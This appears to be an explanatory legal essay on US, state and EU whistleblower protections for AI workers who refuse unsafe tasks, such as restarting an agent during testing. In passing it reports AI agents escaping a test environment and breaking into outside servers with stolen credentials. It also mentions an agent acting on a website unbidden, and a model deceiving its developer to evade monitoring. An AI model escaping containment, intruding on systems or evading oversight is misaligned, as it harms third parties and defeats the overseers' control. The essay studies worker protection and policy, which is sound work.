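# Legal protection for AI workers who refuse tasks they believe are unsafe, and the notice and timing rules attached to it

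## How refusing a task differs from reporting a danger

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Some of these laws also contain a refusal clause, which forbids punishing a worker for declining a task of a specified kind. American aviation workers have this protection, which Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* as a right to refuse work that a worker reasonably believes would break aviation rules.

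Whistleblower legislation has recently begun to address people who build and test AI models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most of the debate has been about their freedom to report. Whether they may also refuse to run a test or release a model they think is unsafe is a separate legal question, and a harder one, because refusal limits the employer's power to decide what work gets done.

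### Dismissal and its limits

In the United States, an employer's power to dismiss rests on at-will employment, the default in every state except Montana. Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law rules that reason out. An employer doesn't need to prove misconduct to dismiss someone, but most like to record a reason. A long-established one is insubordination, which means deliberately refusing a lawful instruction that the employer had the authority to give. In many states, a worker dismissed for misconduct such as insubordination can also lose unemployment benefits. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no at-will rule. An employee there with enough service can challenge an unfair dismissal, but refusing a reasonable instruction can make the dismissal fair.

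Legislatures have added exceptions to at-will employment a few at a time. Each exception defines a protected activity, such as reporting a crime to the authorities, for which an employer may not punish a worker. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a protected activity. If a manager fires an engineer for something that no exception covers, the engineer has no retaliation claim, even if the firing was unjust.

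A worker who has a claim can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or the old job back, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI. The guide also describes a looser exception, created by judges rather than by statute, that typically stops employers from firing people for reasons that go against a clearly established public policy. Its reach varies from state to state, and even with a lawyer's help a worker often cannot tell in advance whether it will apply.

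### Four courses open to a worried worker

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests AI models before release as an at-will employee of an American frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. The model under test is an agent, which carries out tasks on its own, and it has live internet access. During testing, it took an unintended action on an outside website. The team stopped the tests, and nobody has yet explained what happened. On Monday, with release due on Friday, a manager tells the evaluator to restart the tests with internet access still on. The evaluator declines.

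The scenario is less serious than some real events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a hub for AI development (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Declining was one of four things the evaluator could have done that Monday. Another was to restart the tests and report the danger to someone in the company, a government body or the press, the three levels of recipient that Wilson and colleagues distinguish. Reporting passes on information about the danger but does not itself stop the work.

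The evaluator could also have told the manager that the restart was a mistake, then carried it out anyway. Such an objection may also count as a report, because a statute that covers internal reports may cover a complaint to one's own boss. But many objections are disagreements about judgement between two people who know the same facts, and a statute written around the disclosure of information is poorly suited to those.

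Refusing a task means leaving it undone while trying to keep the job, unlike resigning. After a worker resigns, the employer can no longer demand work from them, although it may still have leverage over them through contracts and unvested shares.

Of the four, only refusal requires the worker to openly disobey an instruction while the employer still has full power to punish them. It is also the only one that can by itself keep the agent off the internet on Monday afternoon, though only until the manager finds someone else to connect it.

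### The undone work as a reason to dismiss

Now suppose the law protects only reports. Before declining to run a test, the evaluator emails the company's head of safety about the unexplained action, and the statute covers that email. On Wednesday the company dismisses the evaluator. Without disputing the email or the statute, its lawyers can say, perhaps truthfully, that the company is glad to get such emails but that the evaluator had a test to run and did not run it.

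In most retaliation disputes, by contrast, the two sides disagree about the facts behind the employer's reason, or about whether it was the real reason. When OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026, the company said that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni said that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that the stated problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. ABC News quotes OpenAI's reply that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

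Two other cases are similar. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, lost her job in January 2026 after opposing a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the company cited alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in June 2026, claiming that a co-founder had fired him just before he was to present on AI safety to the leadership. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports the allegations, to which xAI had not yet responded. Both people objected or reported, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they lost their jobs for leaving work undone.

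A worker in that position can try to show that the employer's reason is false or a cover for another. This is already hard. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a firing that matches Beiermeister's and say that almost no one can prove it was retaliation. The evaluator has a harder case, having already admitted the employer's reason on the Monday. The evaluator can only argue that the email also contributed to the firing, perhaps because a colleague who declined the same test without writing to anybody kept their job. An evaluator who declined and sent no email has no claim under such a law.

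Sayidali and colleagues survey the federal proposals of 2025 and 2026, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and discuss only people who disclose. They want Congress to close three gaps: silencing agreements deter people from speaking, the bills leave out unpaid outside testers, and employers can threaten to take back company shares. Closing these gaps would help people who disclose, but would do little for the evaluator who only refuses to restart the agent.

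This may be partly an oversight, but the usual case for whistleblower protection does not extend to refusals without some extra argument. LawAI argues that letting employers fire people for reporting crimes would discourage others from coming forward, and that the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies some interference with freedom of contract. That argument rests on the value of the information workers report, and a refusal may not convey any.

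The better argument for protecting refusals is that they can take effect sooner than reports. Wilson and colleagues note that in aviation, the right to refuse lets workers stop a possibly dangerous activity while somebody investigates. If a release is due on Friday, a report that a regulator reads the following month comes too late to affect the tests, however well the law protects its author.

Employers can reasonably object that a report leaves the decision with the people who answer for it, while a refusal gives it, at least for some hours, to one worker who may be wrong. This objection is awkward for the evaluator, because the refused task is itself a safety test. If the tests stay off and the company still ships on Friday, the product will have been tested less because of the refusal. A refusal clause therefore has to specify which refusals it protects. Wilson and colleagues write that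 state whistleblower laws typically bar employers from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law, a protection they list separately from the one for disclosures. This rule may not help the evaluator much, since restarting a risky test could be legal.

### Refusals in the public record

The best-documented refusal connected with AI work happened in early 2018, when a group of influential software engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build an "air gap". This security feature physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network. Government agencies handling secret data want that separation, and Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates needed to sell it to them. Without it, Google risked missing out on parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Google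 engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), the engineers were not persuaded that Google should use its technology to help the government wage war.

Google made concessions, but their extent is uncertain. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the objections and announced that the company would postpone the feature. Another said that the group had managed to reduce the feature's scope. Admiring colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine". Current and former employees credited the boycott with setting off the larger protests against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage with AI, which Google then chose not to renew.

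Bloomberg relied on four current and former employees who declined to be named or to name the engineers, and Google declined to comment. It was unclear whether the company had dropped the air gap or still meant to build it over the objections, and the work was easy enough that Google could have given it to others. The nine engineers were respected inside the company, and the article mentions no discipline or legal claim, so the episode never tested what protection the law would have given them. They objected on moral grounds and did not say that the feature was dangerous to build or illegal, so a refusal clause written around safety would probably not have covered them.

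*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after AI researchers now have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and "enormous leverage" over their employers. An evaluator whom the company can replace within days has neither.

No well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 matches the evaluator's, in which a worker at an AI company refuses an assigned task as unsafe and the employer responds. The closest is a small episode at xAI in 2025. According to Futurism's *Grok's New Face*, which drew on documents obtained by Business Insider, the company asked more than 200 employees to let it record their faces as they talked with colleagues, so that it could train its chatbot Grok on their expressions, and some opted out. This differs from the evaluator's case because xAI was requesting the workers' own likenesses rather than ordering them to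 run a test.

In 2026, two American workers, a research administrator and a software engineer, won exemptions from using AI at work on humanist and religious grounds. Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work* that neither case sets a precedent, because the employers agreed to the exemptions. Both cases are about using AI, and building or testing it raises different issues.

Few refusals become public, but workers may refuse more often than that. A manager can quietly give the task to someone else, and a worker who has kept the job has little reason to talk about it.

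Resignations are much easier to find. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its deal with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety two months before any of his shares would have vested. The case of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, comes closer to a refusal. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, combining sick leave with holiday, and resigned in October. She stopped all work for the company under cover of leave, rather than turning down a particular assignment.

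Protest has had mixed results since Project Maven. On 4 May, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had responded to pressure over its 2026 Pentagon deal with a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the American military. A day later, Fortune (2026) described a union campaign at DeepMind whose plans included "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work on products such as the Gemini assistant. Strikes are collective stoppages and have their own body of law. But the campaign's demands also include an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, which would be a contractual refusal clause.

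On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. Winning the ballot might not be enough to secure a right to refuse work. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which relies on the union's supporters, reports that in the company's legal view staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. If that is right, staff could get a right to refuse only with the company's consent or through legislation.

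## What AI whistleblower laws and bills say about refusal

Several legislatures have written or debated whistleblower protections for AI workers. The main statutes and bills protect people who pass on information, but none is known to contain a clause protecting workers who refuse tasks. In July 2026, two research and advocacy groups proposed adding such a clause to the leading federal bill, but their clause would cover only refusals of orders to break the law.

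These laws probably omit refusal because they are meant to encourage reporting. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, define a whistleblower programme as a central office that receives, processes and investigates tips. At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation, and they recommend legal protection, rewards, anonymity and advice to bring in more tips. They knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, so a legislator who wanted to protect refusals would find little research to draw on.

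Politics may also play a part. LawAI recommends the leading federal bill partly because it is "minimally burdensome", easy to enforce and attractive to both parties. A right to refuse assigned work would be harder to justify on those grounds.

### A possible clause built on an "AI event"

A refusal clause could forbid an employer to retaliate against a worker who declines a task because they reasonably believe it involves an "AI event", meaning a certain AI-related occurrence or conduct. This is a possible drafting pattern, not the wording of any known bill. In return, the worker would have to act within a reasonable time, either by telling the employer the reason or by making a protected disclosure, which is a report whose type and recipient the statute covers.

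The evaluator who refused to restart the agent must have sincerely believed the task was unsafe, and another evaluator with the same training and facts must be able to share that belief. The belief must also be the reason for the refusal. Someone who declined because they were too busy, and learned about the agent's behaviour only afterwards, would not qualify.

Telling the manager the reason for a refusal gives the company a chance to fix the problem or explain why there isn't one. A worker who distrusts the manager could go to a regulator instead, and the company might then know only that nobody had run the test. Employers would dislike that, and a legislature might respond by requiring notice in every case.

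The time limit differs from what advocates recommend for reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) advises legislators to protect disclosures, spoken or written, however long ago the wrongdoing happened. But a refusal delays work immediately, which gives the employer a stronger claim to a prompt explanation.

The clause's reach would depend mostly on how the statute defined the event. The statute could borrow the definition of "critical safety incidents" from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier developers. That definition includes loss of control of a model, outsiders gaining access to model weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The evaluator could argue that an agent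 acting on an outside website without instructions was a loss of control.

The same bill defines "catastrophic risk", and a right to refuse based on that definition would be far narrower. The evaluator would have to foresee a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or did more than $1 billion of damage. An unexplained action on one website would almost never meet that test.

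Incident definitions also fit refusal poorly because legislators wrote them for reporting, so they describe events that have already happened. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives a developer 72 hours to report once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An evaluator who refuses a task may be worried about what an agent will do later. A workable refusal clause would therefore have to cover events that the worker believes the task would cause or make worse.

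### The leading federal bill

The strongest American proposal for AI workers is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House companion bill, H.R. 3460, with Representative Ted Lieu the same month. Both bills were still pending in December 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

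The U.S. House's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a tester at a small start-up would have the same rights as one at OpenAI.

These workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, for instance by stealing it. They could also report an "AI violation", which covers breaches of federal law connected with AI and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that this is much broader than what California's AI law lets workers report. Sayidali and colleagues argue that including dangers matters because many of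 the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal.

A worker could take such information to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or Congress. The worker could also take it to a supervisor, or to a colleague who the worker reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill forbids retaliation for lawful acts done in providing this information, and for starting, assisting or testifying in an official investigation based on it. It does not list declining a task as a protected act.

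Under this bill, the evaluator's email to the head of safety went to an eligible recipient, but its subject may not qualify for protection. Nobody was trying to steal the model, so the evaluator would need to show a reasonable belief that the company was breaking federal law or failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The company would point out that it stopped the tests as soon as the agent misbehaved.

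In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments to the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the wording about an appropriate response. They argue that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as proof that the worker had no protection, and that no comparable statute makes the worker prove both the danger and the employer's inadequate response. They propose protecting reports of the danger itself. That change would help protect the evaluator's email, but not the refusal.

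If the evaluator told the manager on Monday why restarting was dangerous, the bill might protect that explanation as information given to a supervisor, but not the refusal. Complaints to the Secretary of Labor follow the procedure Congress created for aviation whistleblowers, but the bill leaves out the protection aviation workers have when they refuse work.

### Other proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed whistleblower protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Accounts of the amendment mention no protection for refusals.

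The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a larger bipartisan proposal, circulated as a discussion draft in 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes section 113 as a ban on retaliating against employees or independent contractors for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law. Based on that description, the section is narrower than Grassley's bill because it does not cover dangers that break no law. The summary does not mention refusal either.

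In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as legislative text for one part of the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. The bill as introduced omits the draft's whistleblower section and protects neither reports nor refusals.

That omission is awkward because the bill could give workers a legal duty to refuse some tasks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The emergency order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and took part in the suspended activity. A person who wilfully violated it could face up to ten years in prison.

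If the Secretary had suspended internal use of the agent and the manager told the evaluator to restart it anyway, obeying could be a crime. But if the company fired the evaluator for refusing, the FRONTIER Act would not protect the evaluator, who would have to rely on general employment law.

The two proposals also differ in how far they would let states protect refusals. According to the summary, the Great American draft would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, for three years after enactment. That might have included a state refusal clause written only for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would override a shorter list of state requirements on developers, covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Protection for refusals isn't on that list, so a state clause would probably survive. Neither proposal would override generally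 applicable laws, which gives a cautious state legislator a reason to protect refusals in ordinary employment law.

Some AI workers might get a right to refuse tasks from a bill that is not about AI. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which the U.S. House of Representatives took up in July, would strengthen protection for people working for government contractors and reportedly covers refusals of unlawful orders. AI companies increasingly work for the Pentagon, so such a law could cover some of their staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing public-sector whistleblower protections can sometimes apply to private employees when the government buys AI from their company. Neither the bill nor these existing protections would help an evaluator testing a consumer product.

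### State and European laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the best-known AI whistleblower law now in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains this threshold for employers.

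California's SB 53 does not add a right to refuse tasks, but its whistleblower provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* digest, large developers must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports.

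The evaluator's job would probably fall within that definition. But if the manager asked a network engineer to reconnect the agent instead, the engineer might have no protection under SB 53, even for reporting the danger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes the law for leaving out most people who work at AI companies. The article slightly understates the law's reach when it describes only reports of catastrophic risk as protected, because workers may also report violations of the act.

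That second ground could matter a good deal because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. If the framework promised that staff would investigate unexpected behaviour before resuming a test, an order to resume without that investigation might break the law even if nobody could show a danger to 50 people. The evaluator could report that breach under SB 53, but would need protection from another law to refuse the order.

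New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird gives its effective date as 19 March 2026, but amendments agreed with the legislature moved the date to 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described anti-retaliation provisions in an earlier draft. The version Hochul signed appears to omit them, which would leave New York's AI workers to rely on the state's general labour law.

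METR (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, along with the California, New York and EU laws, among the laws that govern companies such as OpenAI and Google. METR's overview includes whistleblower protections, incident reporting and model evaluation among what these laws establish, but does not mention a right to refuse.

Other states have considered bills, but none has so far produced a model for protecting refusal. The Colorado General Assembly (2025) considered HB25-1212, which would have let AI workers sue developers that retaliated against them for reporting risks and recover at least $10,000, and possibly punitive damages. The bill failed in the 2025 session. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) proposed whistleblower protections for work on frontier models. New Jersey's Assembly passed a resolution urging AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns,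 but it is not binding, as Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* explains.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers a wider group than the American texts, including job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers. A person who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes a separate right under the AI Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. These are all rights to report or complain, so a European evaluator who refused the restart would have to rely on national employment law.

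The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Who has protection | What they may report | Refusal clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; poor responses to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | No |
| Grassley and Coons defence bill amendment | Offered June 2026; no reported adoption | AI workers who disclose | AI-related concerns | None reported |
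| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Discussion draft; absent from the FRONTIER Act | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Violations of federal AI law | None in the official summary |
| California SB 53 | In force | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of the act | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; starts January 2027 | Apparently no AI-specific group | Apparently left to general law | No |
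| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Staff of frontier developers | Matters under the state's frontier AI law | None known |
| Colorado HB25-1212 | Failed in 2025 | Workers at AI developers | Risks to public safety; breaches of law | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Applies since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | No |

### The July 2026 proposal to protect refusals

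The amendments by Gitau and colleagues include the only known refusal clause proposed for an AI-specific bill. The AI Whistleblower Initiative published them in July 2026 with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research organisation. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass Grassley's bill, preferably in a stronger form. The gaps they identify include its lack of protection for people who refuse unlawful orders or help a colleague make a disclosure.

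Their refusal clause would forbid retaliation against a worker for disobeying a directive if the worker has a reasonable belief that it "would require the covered individual to violate" federal law of any kind or a state's AI law. Rules and regulations count as law at both levels. The clause is modeled on a right that federal employees already have. Including state law matters because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, states have been regulating AI faster than Congress.

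The protection would help most when an order is plainly illegal, such as when a manager tells an evaluator to delete a bad test result and send the regulator a report the evaluator knows is false. The evaluator could refuse without having to show that the model was dangerous, and would still be protected if the order turned out to be lawful, as long as the evaluator reasonably believed it was illegal.

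The amendment's wording is less helpful when the legal duty belongs to the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, but an evaluator who follows an order to restart a test in breach of that framework may not personally be breaking the law. An employer could therefore argue that the order did not require the individual to break the law. Gitau and colleagues may not have intended this limit, because their summary of the amendment refers to a directive that requires violating the law and doesn't specify who would violate it. Adding "or the employer" after "the covered individual" would resolve the ambiguity.

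With that correction, safety frameworks could extend the refusal right to some cases it otherwise wouldn't cover. If a company promised in its framework to keep untested agents off the internet, an order to connect one would be unlawful as well as unsafe. But each company writes its own framework, so it could limit refusals by making its promises vaguer.

Even then, the word "require" would be a problem for the evaluator. Restarting the agent might lead it to break into another website, which could violate computer crime law, but the manager has not ordered a break-in. The proposed clause covers refusing an order that cannot be carried out lawfully, and the evaluator is refusing this one because it might lead to harm. A court might read the reasonable belief standard broadly enough to cover that refusal, but it would not have to under the clause's wording.

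If the restart is dangerous but legal, the clause does not protect the evaluator for refusing it. Under the amended bill, the evaluator would be protected for reporting a substantial and specific danger that broke no law, but could be fired for refusing to create that same danger.

There are reasons to accept the narrower rule for refusals. Employers have little legitimate interest in having staff obey illegal orders, and courts are used to deciding whether an instruction would break a law. Deciding whether a lawful test was too dangerous would require them to settle technical questions on which evaluators at the same company may disagree. The narrower rule may also be easier to pass. But it would not protect refusals when they are most useful, which is when a danger is new and no law covers it yet.

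The July clause also has no notice or timing condition. An evaluator who declined an unlawful task would not lose protection for failing to give a reason or to make a disclosure afterwards. A frightened worker would therefore not have to accuse a manager of lawbreaking on the spot. This may not help much in court, however, because the bill forbids retaliation only when it happens *because of* a protected act. An evaluator who had given no reason would have to show that the manager knew or suspected it.

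## General employment law and company policies that already protect some refusals

Without an AI-specific refusal clause, an evaluator fired for refusing to restart the agent would have to rely on laws written for workers in general. The most important is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most companies that train frontier models are headquartered there. LawAI ranks it above every other existing whistleblower law for these companies' employees.

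Section 1102.5 deals with reports and refusals separately. Under subdivision (c), which FindLaw reproduces, employers may not punish a worker for refusing to take part in something that "would result in a violation" of state or federal law, or of a local rule or regulation. The worker doesn't have to give a reason or report anything. The statute's definition of an employer also includes some businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor, which may help testers whom an AI company hires through an agency.

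This wording is broader in one respect than the clause that Gitau and colleagues proposed for the federal bill in July 2026, because it applies whether the worker or the company would be breaking the law. If restarting the agent would break a promise in the company's safety framework, and so violate SB 53, the evaluator could refuse to take part. No court is known to have ruled on such a claim.

### When the worker is wrong about the law

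Patrick Nejadian supervised the approval of septic systems for Los Angeles County. After a wildfire destroyed homes in Tujunga Canyon, the owners wanted to rebuild with their existing septic systems. Nejadian testified that his director told him to disregard parts of "the Code" and sign off. He declined, and his superiors approved the projects themselves. His next performance review had lower ratings and described him as resistant to guidance. He later missed out on promotions and sued, and a jury awarded him almost $300,000 for retaliation.

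In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal held that a worker who reports a violation needs only a reasonable belief that it happened, but a worker who refuses a task must show that the task would actually have broken the law. The worker has to identify both the activity and the specific statute, rule or regulation it would violate. A judge then decides whether the activity would violate that law before a jury considers whether the employer retaliated.

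Nejadian had mostly spoken of the code in general terms. For the two properties he could identify, the plumbing code let the county grant exceptions for buildings lost to fire, and he hadn't proved that the county exceeded those exceptions. His lawyer also argued that one approval violated the county's guidelines for rebuilding after fires. The court answered that guidelines are not statutes, rules or regulations, so refusing to violate them is not protected.

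The decision follows the statute's wording, since the subdivision on reports includes the phrase "reasonable cause to believe" and the one on refusals does not. One argument for the difference is that a mistaken report harms an employer less than a mistaken refusal. But the result is hard on workers, who have to decide whether to refuse an order without knowing how a judge will read the law years later. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes an order is illegal is protected when emailing the head of safety about it, but can be fired for refusing to carry it out.

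The phrase "would result" is a serious obstacle for the evaluator, because restarting the agent only *might* lead it to break into another website, and nobody knows how likely that is. The court in *Nejadian* treated illegality as a question of law that needs no findings of fact. That approach works better for a septic permit than for an agent whose behaviour is in dispute.

The ruling on guidelines also weakens the argument based on safety frameworks. SB 53 gives a framework legal force that the county's guidelines lacked, but if the framework let senior staff approve exceptions, the evaluator would be in roughly the same position as Nejadian.

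Workers who refuse a task are more likely to be protected when a regulation is precise. In *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center* (California Court of Appeal, 2015), a hospital said it had dismissed a nurse for "her refusal to perform her lawful job duties as directed." She had declined to run cardiac stress tests without the detailed written procedures that California requires when nurses do this work. The court revived her case because the hospital's documents did not meet those requirements. Few rules on testing AI models are as specific as the ones she relied on.

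Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law. LawAI imagines a company that releases a model after its own tests show that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), the model gives extremely effective help with making bioweapons. Unless the release is illegal, the section protects neither an employee who reports it nor one who refuses to carry it out. SB 53 has since protected some of these reports.

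### New York, New Jersey and Illinois

Other states have drawn these lines differently, as a comparison of their general whistleblower laws shows.

| State law | Protects a refusal if the worker is wrong about the law? | Protects a refusal of a lawful but dangerous task? | Must the worker tell the employer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5(c) | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes, if the belief was reasonable | Yes, if the worker reasonably believes that the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | Only before a report to a public body |
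| New Jersey Conscientious Employee Protection Act | Yes, if the belief was reasonable | Only if the task conflicts with a clear mandate of public policy | Only before a report to a public body, and in writing |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if the belief was in good faith | No | No |

New York's law is the strongest of the four for the evaluator. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* protects a worker who discloses an activity that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects a worker who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity," so both grounds also apply to refusals. *Old Labor Law Section 740*, from the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, reproduces an earlier version that protected only refusals to take part in an actual violation of law. The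 broader wording took effect in 2022.

New York's ordinary labour law gives AI workers a stronger right to refuse dangerous work than California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 do combined, even though the RAISE Act, New York's AI law, appears to give them no whistleblower protection of its own. The labour law also covers independent contractors who aren't themselves employers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in New York.

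The evaluator would still have to describe a substantial and specific danger to health or safety. "The agent did something odd and nobody knows why" may be too vague. A concern that the agent could get into a hospital's systems would be stronger, especially with logs showing that it had tried something similar. Damage to an online shop may not count as a danger to public safety. A worker who sues also risks being ordered to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

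New York requires workers to tell their employer first only if they plan to disclose a problem to a public body. The evaluator could therefore decline on Monday without raising the problem first. Before calling a regulator, though, the evaluator would have to make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The law waives that duty in several situations, including when the public faces an imminent and serious danger or when the evaluator reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act.

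New Jersey's 1986 act is unusual in protecting wider grounds for refusing than for reporting. It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, fraudulent or criminal. It also protects workers who refuse to take part in such activity, or in anything they reasonably believe is incompatible with "a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment. That phrase builds on *Pierce v. Ortho*, a 1980 New Jersey case about a doctor who objected to a drug trial.

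In 1998 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist at Mobil who had told managers of the company's Japanese subsidiary to stop selling petrol with dangerously high levels of benzene. The court found a clear mandate of public policy against exposing the public to a known toxin, even though the people at risk were in Japan. An AI evaluator would need to find a comparable source of policy, perhaps in the laws against breaking into computers, because the evaluator's own judgement that a model is too risky wouldn't be enough.

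Like California's law, the refusal clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain refusals prohibited* used to cover only activities that "would result in a violation" of state or federal law. Under an amendment in force since January 2025, it covers activities that the employee has "a good faith belief" would result in a violation. California's legislature could undo the main holding of *Nejadian* with an equally small amendment.

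Illinois's current *Whistleblower Act* protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law, but it protects workers who refuse a task only if they believe that taking part would be illegal. Legislators revised both provisions in the same amendment, so the difference looks deliberate. The July proposal in Congress makes the same distinction.

### Dismissals that violate public policy

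Where no statute applies, a dismissed worker may still be able to sue under the exception judges have made for dismissals that violate public policy. In California's leading case, Gordon Tameny said the oil company Atlantic Richfield fired him for refusing to take part in an illegal price-fixing scheme. He managed the company's relations with independent petrol stations around Bakersfield, and said it had pressed him to threaten and cajole them into cutting their prices. Its personnel records listed the reason for his dismissal as incompetence and unsatisfactory performance.

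In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a fired worker's suit go ahead and held that an employer who fires someone for refusing to commit a crime commits a tort, a wrong separate from any breach of contract. A worker who wins can therefore seek damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages.

California courts later required the public policy to rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim by an inspector who said he had lost his job for objecting when his employer shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The court found the policy in federal aviation safety regulations. The inspector's job was much like the evaluator's, but few comparable regulations cover AI testing. A Californian evaluator could try to base a claim on SB 53.

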